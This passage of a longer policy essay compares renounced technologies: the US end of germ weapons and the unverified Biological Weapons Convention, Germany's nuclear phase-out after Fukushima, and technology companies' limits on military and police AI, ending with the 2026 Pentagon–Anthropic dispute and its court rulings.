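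Congress also restricted the testing, transport and procurement of chemical and biological weapons through a new law on 19 November (Interdepartmental Political-Military Group, *Annual Review of United States Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs*, 1970). Nixon announced his decision six days later, just under seven months after Laird's memo and twenty months after the sheep died. The decision needed no vote because a president can close a weapons program by order.

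Toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce, took a little longer to renounce. They do not multiply or spread from person to person, so officials could argue that they were chemical weapons and that the Army could keep them. A second paper in the Meselson archive, *What Policy for Toxins?*, circulated in January 1970. On 14 February Nixon also renounced toxin weapons, however they were made. An exemption would have looked odd, with the Army running a toxin plant next to a biological weapons plant it had promised to close.

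The Army destroyed its stocks between 1971 and 1973. A Senate investigation in 1975 found that the Central Intelligence Agency still had a small supply of toxin despite the order, but no evidence has emerged that anyone secretly continued the offensive program.

### Conscience or calculation

Nixon gave moral reasons in public, speaking of weapons "repugnant to the conscience of mankind" and of epidemics that might harm future generations. His speechwriter William Safire later recalled him saying in private that the United States would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

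The treatment of chemical weapons helps separate the two motives. The Geneva Protocol condemned both kinds of weapon, and chemical weapons had caused the scandals, so nerve gas should have been given up first if public disgust had determined the choice. But the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which set out the decision for the agencies, kept lethal chemical weapons for retaliation and renounced only their first use. It exempted tear gas and herbicides, which US forces were using in Vietnam, from that pledge. It also abolished the term CBW (chemical and biological warfare), so that officials could defend the chemical program while ending the biological one.

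Military value therefore explains the choice of weapon better than moral condemnation does. The comparison isn't perfect, because many people feared a deliberate epidemic more than gas, and a weapon that nobody can control is objectionable on both moral and military grounds. The condemnation still mattered. The germ program had been of doubtful use for years, but no president had reviewed it, and the protests gave Laird and Kissinger a reason to ask what it was for. The protests also meant that keeping the weapons would do political damage, which the staff could weigh against their small benefits. If the Joint Chiefs had been able to show that germs would win a war in Europe, the same protests would probably have failed.

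It is harder to judge how much the interest in keeping cheap weapons from other countries influenced the decision. The council's staff noted that almost any industrial country could make biological weapons at relatively low cost, which was Meselson's premise. But in their summary they mainly emphasized the weapons' poor military value. Meselson's argument explains why Nixon wanted other countries to follow, even though ending only the American program would have saved the money and quieted the critics.

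### A treaty without inspectors

Only Canada had backed the British draft before Nixon's announcement. American support improved its prospects, and in March 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand for a joint treaty on chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972, less than two and a half years after Nixon's speech.

The Senate was slower. According to the State Department, Nixon had asked it to approve the Geneva Protocol, but senators objected to the exemption for tear gas and herbicides, and the Senate approved neither the Protocol nor the Convention during his first term. It approved both in December 1974. The Convention came into force on 26 March 1975 and, according to The Washington Times (2025), has 189 member states.

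Members of the Biological Weapons Convention may not develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. The same experiment can therefore be legal or illegal, depending on its purpose. Nixon's own memorandum shows how blurred the boundary is, since it allowed research into the offensive uses of germs where defense required it.

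The Convention set up no inspectorate. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain each had a veto there. The Soviet Union had long resisted inspections on its territory. The United States accepted a treaty without them largely for the same reason it had found the weapons easy to give up: it thought they were of little use, so a cheater would gain little.

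### The Soviet program

Soviet leaders judged the weapons differently. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that held the official copies of the treaty. Within two years of signing it, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise while developing biological weapons for the military. The program grew to employ tens of thousands of people and was the largest of its kind in history.

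American officials could not have foreseen this in 1969. The council's staff admitted that intelligence on biological weapons was very limited, and wrote that no country was known to regard them as important to its security. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States in 1992, later said that many of his colleagues had assumed Nixon was lying and thought they were keeping up with a secret American program. Alibek changed his mind only in December 1991, when he visited the old American sites with a Soviet delegation and saw that the weapons work had stopped.

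That account comes from someone with reasons to make his own past look defensible, and the Soviet military might have continued regardless of what it believed. Even so, it suggests that inspections could help countries show they are complying, as well as catch cheaters. The United States had kept its promise for twenty years but had no accepted way to prove it to its main rival.

In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected an accident at a military laboratory and said so publicly in 1980, but it could not send anyone to investigate. Meselson was among the Western scientists who found the meat explanation plausible.

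Meselson finally got to Sverdlovsk with a team of researchers in 1992. Local doctors had hidden some of their records and tissue samples from the security service. The team plotted where the victims had been on 2 April 1979 and found that most had been in a narrow strip that ran south from the military laboratory, in the direction of that day's wind. Farm animals had died farther along the same line. Bad meat would not have produced this pattern, and in 1994 Meselson and his colleagues concluded that spores had escaped from the laboratory.

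By then Russia had admitted much of the truth. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, had defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed the program, and the British and American governments then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it in private. In 1992, thirteen years after the deaths, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak, conceded that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty, and ordered the offensive work to stop.

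In the invented doping example, a ban stops working once the chance of being caught is too low. The Convention left that chance close to zero for a closed country with loyal scientists. The norm still had some effect, though far more on what Soviet officials admitted than on what they built. The Soviet government hid the program at great expense and lied about Sverdlovsk, which it would hardly have done if it thought other countries would regard the weapons as normal.

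### Attempts to add verification

In September 1992 Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to exchange visits, but the arrangement collapsed in the mid-1990s over disputes that included access to Russian military laboratories. The US government concluded in 2021 that Russia still had an offensive program, which Russia denies.

A wider effort to negotiate a legally binding protocol on verification also failed. Treaty members began talks in 1995, but in 2001 the administration of George W. Bush rejected the draft, arguing that its inspections would miss cheaters while exposing the secrets of American drug companies and defensive research. Both objections have some force, because equipment for making vaccines can also make weapons and companies do guard their methods. But the rejection left the Convention without inspectors, while the chemical weapons treaty of 1993 has them despite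 similar commercial worries.

Members returned to the subject in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the Convention. In September 2025 President Donald Trump unexpectedly told the United Nations that the United States would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust." Fluegel (2025), at the Carnegie Endowment, was among those who outlined how AI might help. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) is much more skeptical. In December 2025 American officials brought no working paper to Geneva, spoke mostly about other uses of AI, and avoided an audience member's questions about how people could come to trust such a system. The working group failed to finish its report that month, and Russia blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting.

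By late August 2026 delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the report's text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The figure overstates their progress, since any country can still block the whole document and would then not be bound by the parts it had accepted. Russia and Iran have raised objections in recent sessions. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes another old dispute, in which some countries want easier access to biological materials and technology while others insist on the right to refuse exports.

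The United Nations' *Session Program* (2026) schedules the group's last meeting for 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, has warned that the process "risks imploding" without an agreement. Even if states agreed to the whole draft, it would create another working group to develop possible verification measures rather than send out inspectors.

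The UN secretary-general can already investigate alleged use of chemical or biological weapons under procedures from around 1990. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) that Russia, China, Iran and 15 other countries called for a review of those procedures in October 2026. But the mechanism covers the use of weapons, not their development, so it would not have given anyone the right to enter Biopreparat's laboratories.

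## Germany's exit from nuclear power after Fukushima

In December 2010 the German government gave the country's nuclear power stations longer to run. An accident struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan on 11 March 2011, and on 30 June, under the same German government, parliament voted to close all the country's stations by 2022. Anyone could check whether Germany kept its promise because, unlike the Soviet germ weapons program, nuclear power stations cannot be run in secret.

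### The law of 2002 and the extension of 2010

Germans had protested at nuclear sites since the 1970s, and opposition to nuclear power was one of the founding causes of the Green party. In 1986 fallout from the Chernobyl accident in Soviet Ukraine reached much of the country. The Greens entered the national government in 1998 as the junior partner of the Social Democrats (SPD), and the two parties passed a phase-out law in 2002. The law banned new reactors and limited how much more electricity each existing one could produce, equivalent to an average working life of 32 years, according to *The nuclear phase-out in Germany* by BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste. Two reactors had closed under the law by 2005.

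The center-right parties never accepted the phase-out. In 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition of Christian Democrats (the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU) and Free Democrats called nuclear power a "bridging technology" needed until renewable energy could take over. The coalition extended the lives of the 17 reactors by an average of 12 years but kept the ban on new ones. The extension revived the protest movement. On 4 March 2011, a week before the accident, 214 SPD and Green members of parliament challenged it in the Constitutional Court, according to the German Environment Agency's *SPD und Grüne reichen Klage gegen Laufzeitverlängerung der Atomkraftwerke ein*.

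### From the accident to the vote

The earthquake of 11 March cut the power lines to Fukushima Daiichi, and a tsunami about 15 meters high then flooded the backup generators in the basement. The plant's design allowed for a wave of 5.7 meters, according to *The Shelf Life of a Socio-Technical Disaster* (Hoffman and Durlak, 2016). Without cooling, three reactors melted down over the next few days.

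The day after the earthquake, the Green leaders Claudia Roth and Cem Özdemir said the disaster showed that nuclear power was uncontrollable "even in a high-tech country like Japan." Supporters of nuclear power had been able to blame Chernobyl on Soviet engineering, but Fukushima was the first accident of such severity in a light-water reactor of Western design.

On 14 March Merkel announced a three-month halt to the lifetime extension. A news report reposted in linksunten's *Germany to Reconsider Nuclear Policy* (2011) noted that her party faced elections in Baden-Württemberg and Rhineland-Palatinate on 27 March. At that stage the government spoke of closing perhaps two old plants. A day later, after Merkel had met five state premiers, the number rose to seven, the reactors that had started up before the end of 1980 (*Merkel shuts down seven nuclear reactors*, 2011). An eighth reactor was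 already off the grid.

Germany's conduct began to change within four days of the accident, before the law did. Die Linke (2011), the Left party, called the halt a conjuring trick to get the government past the state elections. In its leaflet of 18 March, the party also argued that a chancellor cannot suspend an act of parliament, so the government had taken the old reactors offline under a clause on averting danger, and the extension of reactor lifetimes was still in force.

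About 250,000 people demonstrated across the country in the weeks after the accident. The halt may have been meant to save the CDU in Baden-Württemberg, which the party had governed for almost six decades, but it lost power there on 27 March. Winfried Kretschmann then became the first Green premier of a German state.

Merkel's government had meanwhile set up an ethics commission, which concluded that Germany could give up nuclear power within a decade. Merkel cited the commission's report at the end of May when she announced that the seven reactors would stay closed and the rest would close by 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *Last decade of German nuclear power*.

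In 2011, German politicians and voters changed how much nuclear risk they would accept, and inspectors had found no new defect that forced the country to abandon nuclear power. BASE's *After Fukushima* summarizes Germany's report for the European Union's stress test, a safety review of nuclear plants that followed the accident. The report found German reactors highly robust against external events and failures of safety systems, though emergency planning could improve.

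The Bundestag, the lower house, passed the exit by 513 votes to 79, with eight abstentions. DW's *Phaseout confirmed* (2011) reports that the SPD and the Greens put aside their hopes for an earlier date, and that the Left, which wanted a faster exit, was the only party to vote against. The upper house agreed on 8 July. The law took effect on 6 August. It canceled the extension, restored the quotas of 2002 and permanently closed eight reactors. The Bundestag vote came 111 days after the earthquake. It helped that legislators could go back to a law they had amended only months before.

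### What voters thought

Anonymous surveys from before and after Fukushima point mostly to people changing their minds, though sudden changes of opinion can also come from people voicing doubts they had kept quiet.

*Avoiding vote loss by changing policy positions* (Meyer and Schoen, 2015) used online surveys in which people placed themselves on a scale from −5 (close every plant immediately) to +5 (build more). The average fell from −1.02 in mid-2010 to −2.24 in March 2011. Supporters of the CDU and CSU moved furthest, from +1.46 to −1.34, and were still at −1.03 in late summer. Because the surveys were anonymous, these supporters had little reason to hide an anti-nuclear opinion before the accident.

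The March figure for CDU and CSU supporters is based on only 92 people, and each survey questioned different people. The researchers added the nuclear questions on 14 March, the day Merkel announced the halt, so some of the 92 may have been following their chancellor rather than reacting to the accident in Japan.

Most voters did not trust the conversion. In May 72 percent of Germans found the government's change of position not credible. But about 60 percent of CDU and CSU supporters believed it, compared with roughly 12 percent of opposition supporters. Meyer and Schoen then estimated how the CDU and CSU's own supporters would have voted if they had still seen the parties as pro-nuclear as in 2010. Between 9 and 14 percent of them would have deserted, with the Greens gaining the most. Merkel's reversal thus won hardly any new votes but probably prevented a sizable loss. (This is a simulation,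 and Meyer and Schoen acknowledge that they cannot tell whether party leaders actually reasoned this way.)

### The same accident in other countries

A review by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) found that government responses to Fukushima ranged from phasing out nuclear power to expanding it. Britain had little debate and essentially no change of policy, according to *Climate policies after Fukushima*.

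In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered safety checks and set up a task force, which reported in July 2011 that a sequence of events like Fukushima's was unlikely there. The task force made 12 recommendations, including better protection for backup power. It also called the commission's approach to safety incomplete without a strong program for dealing with the unexpected, yet Hoffman and Durlak found no sign that officials considered producing less nuclear power. French regulators also responded with safety requirements, telling operators to build a "hardened safety core" of vital equipment. In 2015 France passed a law to cut nuclear power's share of its electricity from 75 to 50 percent, but the law's sponsors presented the cut as a way to diversify supply.

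Even Japan returned to nuclear power. Its share of the country's electricity fell from 29 percent in 2010 to under 2 percent in 2013, but operators began restarting reactors in 2015.

Hoffman and Durlak give three reasons for the German exception: a renewable energy industry ready to replace nuclear power, cultural ties with Japan that campaigners could draw on, and the moral authority of the ethics commission. The first is convincing, because renewables had doubled their share of German electricity from 10 to 20 percent between 2005 and 2011, which made an exit look feasible. The cultural ties seem a much weaker explanation. Hoffman and Durlak trace them to the German advisers of a nineteenth-century emperor and to the wartime alliance, but the United States also has close ties with Japan and hardly reacted. Merkel appointed the commission after she had taken seven reactors offline, so it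 can explain why the exit became permanent better than why it began.

Dependence on nuclear power helps explain why France, which got about 74 percent of its electricity from reactors in 2010, did not follow Germany in abandoning it. It cannot explain why the United States also kept its reactors, since nuclear power's share there was about 20 percent, slightly below Germany's 23.

Public alarm is not enough either. American support for building more plants fell from 57 percent in 2008 to 43 percent after the accident, and thousands of people protested in France. But neither country had a large party that already wanted to close the reactors and stood to gain votes from saying so. This fits *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*, in which Bernardi and colleagues compare 12 democracies. They suggest that an accident is more likely to change policy where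 intense protest agrees with public opinion and has major political allies, and that such protest is more likely where organizations and a debate already exist. Germany met all these conditions, and it also had elections 16 days after the accident and a phase-out law to return to. These conclusions are offered as hypotheses, and the countries are too few and too different to show which conditions were necessary for Germany's exit.

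### The last closures and the compensation

The remaining nine reactors closed over twelve years. One shut down in each of 2015, 2017 and 2019, and three more at the end of 2021. The last three were due to close at the end of 2022, but Russia had invaded Ukraine that February and Germany was short of gas. Parliament let them run only three and a half months longer, until 15 April 2023, without new fuel.

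The operators had not agreed to the post-Fukushima exit, and they sued. In December 2016 the Constitutional Court ruled that the exit was lawful but that the companies deserved compensation. In 2020 the same court rejected the government's first attempt at a compensation law. The government settled in 2021 for about €2.43 billion, and in return the companies dropped all their cases, according to the German government's *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power*. Sweden's Vattenfall received €1.425 billion and Germany's RWE €880 million, while two other companies received much smaller sums. Clean Energy Wire's *German govt decides amended nuclear law, settles disputes with plant operators* reports that nearly all of the money was for electricity that RWE and Vattenfall could no longer produce in their own plants. The rest covered investments the companies had made because of the 2010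 extension.

A government that reverses itself this fast may have to compensate companies that relied on its earlier decision. Germany's compensation was modest, and the larger losses fell on people who had no contract with the government.

### Coal and air pollution

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. They trained a model on hourly data to predict how much each power station produces for given demand, fuel prices and renewable supply. Then they ran the model with and without the closures. Coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and pollution from burning coal shortens lives.

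In their working paper, Jarvis and colleagues estimated the cost of the phase-out at $12 billion a year. According to the online magazine Grist, they also estimated that keeping the reactors open would have prevented 1,100 deaths a year from air pollution. In the published version (2022), they lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, most of which is still the value they place on lives lost to air pollution.

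Between 2011 and 2017, wind, solar and hydroelectric power grew by more than enough to replace the closed reactors. But if the reactors had kept running, the new wind and solar farms could have replaced coal instead. Germany would then have burned a third less coal and a quarter less gas for electricity, according to the working paper.

Ramana and Delumeau (2020) object that Germany cut both nuclear power and coal. Electricity from coal rose from 272 terawatt-hours in 2011 to 299 in 2013 but fell to 241 by 2018, and carbon dioxide emissions fell from 731 million tonnes in 2011 to 620 million in 2019. The common claim that the exit sent Germany back to coal for good is therefore false. But these figures are not evidence against the findings of Jarvis and colleagues, who compare Germany with a hypothetical Germany that kept its reactors rather than with its own past.

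A better objection is that the exit may have sped up the building of renewables. *Nuclear phase-out can we catch up on CO2 emissions?* (Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi, 2025) compares Germany with a "synthetic" Germany, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to resemble it before the phase-out. Fossil fuel emissions fell more slowly in the real Germany at first, but the gap had disappeared by 2023 because renewables grew faster there. This reflects well on the climate policy of the 2020s, but it does not undo the deaths of the years before. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) also reports that the shift to coal and imports remains even after accounting for faster investment in renewables.

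Mark Delucchi, a researcher at Berkeley, told Grist that everyone already knew coal did more harm than nuclear power, and that the important question was how much nuclear power the world should have in the long run. That is a fair point about energy policy, but if everyone knew in 2011 that coal did more harm, the order in which Germany closed its power stations is even harder to defend.

The size of the phase-out's toll remains uncertain. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (Pineda et al., 2025) puts it at 5,800 avoidable deaths and 230 million tonnes of greenhouse gases. In 2026 WePlanet, a campaign group that supports nuclear power, estimated more than 24,000 deaths and about 950 million tonnes. Because the estimates differ by a factor of four, neither deserves much trust as an exact number, but both indicate that the phase-out increased deaths and emissions.

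Against these deaths stands the accident that the closures may have prevented. A rough calculation shows how likely it would have to be. Suppose a severe accident in Germany would cost €500 billion. If the closures cost €3 billion a year, they break even only if they lower the yearly chance of an accident by

3 / 500 = 0.6 percentage points,

and at €8 billion a year the figure is 1.6 points. About 430 reactors were running worldwide for most of the 25 years from Chernobyl to Fukushima. Two severe accidents in some 10,750 reactor-years is about 0.02 percent per reactor per year, or 0.2 percent for ten reactors. That is a third of what the lower cost estimate requires, and it assumes that German reactors were as dangerous as the world average, Chernobyl's included. Someone who thinks an accident would cost well over €1.5 trillion, or who minds one catastrophe more than the same number of scattered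 deaths, could still favor the exit. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to overestimate the risk or cost of an accident significantly to think the closures worthwhile.

Jarvis told Grist that air pollution had been "a second order consideration at best" in the German debate, which was mostly about prices and carbon. In 2015, 81 percent of Germans still supported the exit. Deschenes suggests that people remember Chernobyl, whereas nobody can trace a particular death from lung or heart disease to a particular coal plant. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes a similar imbalance among regulators, who are blamed if something they approve goes wrong but get little credit if it goes well. In the spring of 2011, a politician who kept an old reactor open would have been blamed for any accident there, but no politician was going to lose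 an election over coal.

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Friedrich Merz, the CDU chancellor who took office in 2025, has called the exit a serious strategic mistake, although his own party carried it out. In a speech to a chamber of commerce, he complained that Germany now lacked generating capacity and had the most expensive energy transition in the world (Verkkouutiset's *Saksan liittokansleri*). His objections mainly concern prices and security of supply, and have little to do with air pollution.

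BASE defends the decision, arguing that Russia's war, in which nuclear plants came under attack for the first time, has strengthened the case against having them. It also argues that Germany needs a fixed end date to find a permanent site for the waste, since Germans would be less willing to accept one if the amount of waste kept growing. Both points have some weight, but Germany still has to store its existing waste, and it had not found a site when it closed its last reactors, more than a decade after the exit began.

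The CDU has proposed studying whether the last reactors could restart, but observers consider a restart unlikely because of the cost. Finland could leave the landmine treaty and order new mines within a few years, but a reactor is much harder to bring back once its owner has started dismantling it. The plants may well stay closed even if opinion changes.

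## Technology companies' limits on police and military AI

A technology company can reverse a promise far more easily than Germany can reopen a closed nuclear reactor, sometimes just by editing a web page. In 2018 and 2020, employees and protesters pushed some of the largest American technology companies to limit their work for the military and the police. By the end of April 2026, OpenAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for all lawful purposes, and Google had reportedly agreed to similar terms.

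### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon program that used AI to interpret drone video. After news reports in March 2018 revealed that Google was helping, employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel Google's involvement and promise that the company would never build "warfare technology." More than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed the letter by 4 April, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018). The number of signatures later passed 4,000.

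Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'* records that Google called its work on Maven "non-offensive," although the program could also have improved the targeting of drone strikes. Common Dreams (2018) quotes employees replying to the argument that Microsoft and Amazon were doing the same by saying that this made the contract no less risky for Google, which reached directly into the lives of billions of users. The employees made a business case as well as a moral one. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* reprints their warning that Maven would damage Google's brand and "its ability to compete for talent."

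About a dozen Google employees resigned in May. One, quoted in Wccftech's *Google Goes Through First Known Mass Resignations as Employees Quit*, said they could no longer recommend joining the company and saw no reason to stay. More than 200 academics supported the protest, including Asaro, who asked whether a company with users worldwide should strengthen one country's military.

On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. Six days later Pichai published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Casilli (2018), in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology*, pointed out that Google still intended to work with the military.

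Google adopted written principles nine weeks after it was publicly condemned for its work on Project Maven. The government had not asked it to stop that work, and nobody outside the company could enforce the principles. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, so the protest changed Google's conduct much more than the Pentagon's.

### The facial recognition pauses of June 2020

On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and protests against racist policing spread across the United States. Critics of facial recognition, which had played no part in the killing, had been collecting evidence for years. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that classifies a person's sex from a photograph and found error rates of up to 35 percent for darker-skinned women and under 1 percent for lighter-skinned men. The same year,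 the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition software, which wrongly matched 28 of them with arrest photographs. Some Amazon employees and shareholders had asked the company to stop selling Rekognition to the police, and it had refused.

On 8 June 2020, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of Congress that IBM no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software and opposed the use of such technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. On 10 June, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition software, Rekognition, and said it hoped this would give Congress time to write rules. On 11 June, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until a national law governed it. All three announcements came within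 17 days of George Floyd's murder.

Each promise had a gap. IBM had given up only "general purpose" products, and in 2023 it took on a contract worth about £55 million to build the British Home Office a system that matches fingerprints and faces. IBM said this was consistent with its promise because the system was not designed to pick faces out of a crowd. Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely in 2021, but in January 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. Microsoft's promise covered police departments but not federal agencies. That promise lasted, and in 2024 Microsoft also barred American police departments from using its OpenAI-based service for facial recognition. Congress never passed the law that would have released Microsoft from its promise.

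The promises also cost the companies fairly little revenue. Microsoft was not selling facial recognition to American police departments, and the technology was a small business for IBM. Amazon did have police customers, which may be why it initially promised to pause sales for only a year. Police forces could still buy from specialists such as Clearview AI, which did not pause.

The event that forced the decision had little to do with the technology, as in 1969, when anger over nerve gas helped end the American germ weapons program. The event made any sale to the police embarrassing for a few weeks, which was enough for companies that already had doubts or little revenue at stake.

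### OpenAI and Google drop their military limits

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses of its models. The company then deleted the phrase without announcing it, and journalists noticed within days. OpenAI still prohibited people from using its models to develop weapons or harm anyone. It said it wanted to permit some national security work, such as a cybersecurity project with the Pentagon's research agency.

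Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, six years and eight months after making it. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, defended the change by citing global competition for AI leadership, according to NewsGhana's *Hundreds of Google Staff Demand CEO Block Pentagon's Classified AI Access*. Later that year the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with several AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

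### The ultimatum to Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top secret clearance with those two limits in place, after 18 months of vetting.

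In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department, which now calls itself the Department of War, to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to comply. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

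At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not cooperate. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company doing business with the military from commercial dealings with Anthropic. Agencies began blocking Claude that day.

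OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the same day. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI argues that its arrangement protects these better than Anthropic's original contract did. It runs the models in its own cloud, keeps its own safety software on them, and involves engineers with security clearances. OpenAI also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk, and asked it to offer every AI company the same terms.

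The contract gives the government more room than the red lines suggest. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes," and the ban on using it to independently direct autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or the department's own policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. After a few days, the company added explicit language against deliberately tracking Americans, including with data bought from commercial brokers. These are real limits, but outsiders cannot check whether they are followed on a classified network.

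### The arguments on each side

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei gives different reasons for the two restrictions. He argues that surveillance law has fallen behind the technology. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent this. He objects to fully autonomous weapons because he thinks current models make too many mistakes to be trusted with them, though he accepts that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defense. Anthropic offered to help make these weapons more reliable, and to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it preferred one.

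The Pentagon's main argument is that elected officials and the law determine how the armed forces may fight. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Nobody would want to depend on such a call during an attack. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, stresses the uncertainty when a supplier of critical technology "reserves control over lawful military uses." That uncertainty matters because the military has to plan around its tools, and few companies can supply the most capable models.

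The Pentagon also came to doubt Anthropic's intentions. Fortune (2026) reports that an executive at the software company Palantir interpreted a question from Anthropic about a military raid as disapproval of Claude's use in it, and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied raising such a concern. Michael later cited the episode as one reason for the designation, along with Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press."

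Both sides agree on more than their public statements suggest. Amodei accepts that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, and Judge Lin held that it was free to do so. Whether the government may also punish a company for the terms it sets is a harder question.

On that question, the record supports Anthropic. Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk before the dispute became public. A threat to compel a company to supply the military is hard to reconcile with a claim that the company is too dangerous to use. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here." The government had also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

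Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so its two limits depended almost entirely on the Pentagon keeping its word. OpenAI was right to identify this as a weakness in Anthropic's position, even if its own contract is more permissive.

### Two designations and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws. Lin suspended the government's measures in California on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. She also found that the designation did not meet the terms of the first law, which concerns sabotage and subversion by an adversary.

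On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic may have "noble intentions" but held that the second law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the model would refuse a task the Pentagon considered authorized. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions," according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

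Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, and the Washington judges wrote that they had "no quarrel" with the California decision. Together, the rulings let the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their defense work, but do not let the government ban it everywhere.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its main objection, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, is that the majority turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach any government contractor. On 18 November, the administration opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree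 to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon has not softened its position. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael as telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. That list is broader than the two restrictions in the court record. He also said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities," though it had relied on Anthropic's models during the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

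### Why staff pressure stopped working

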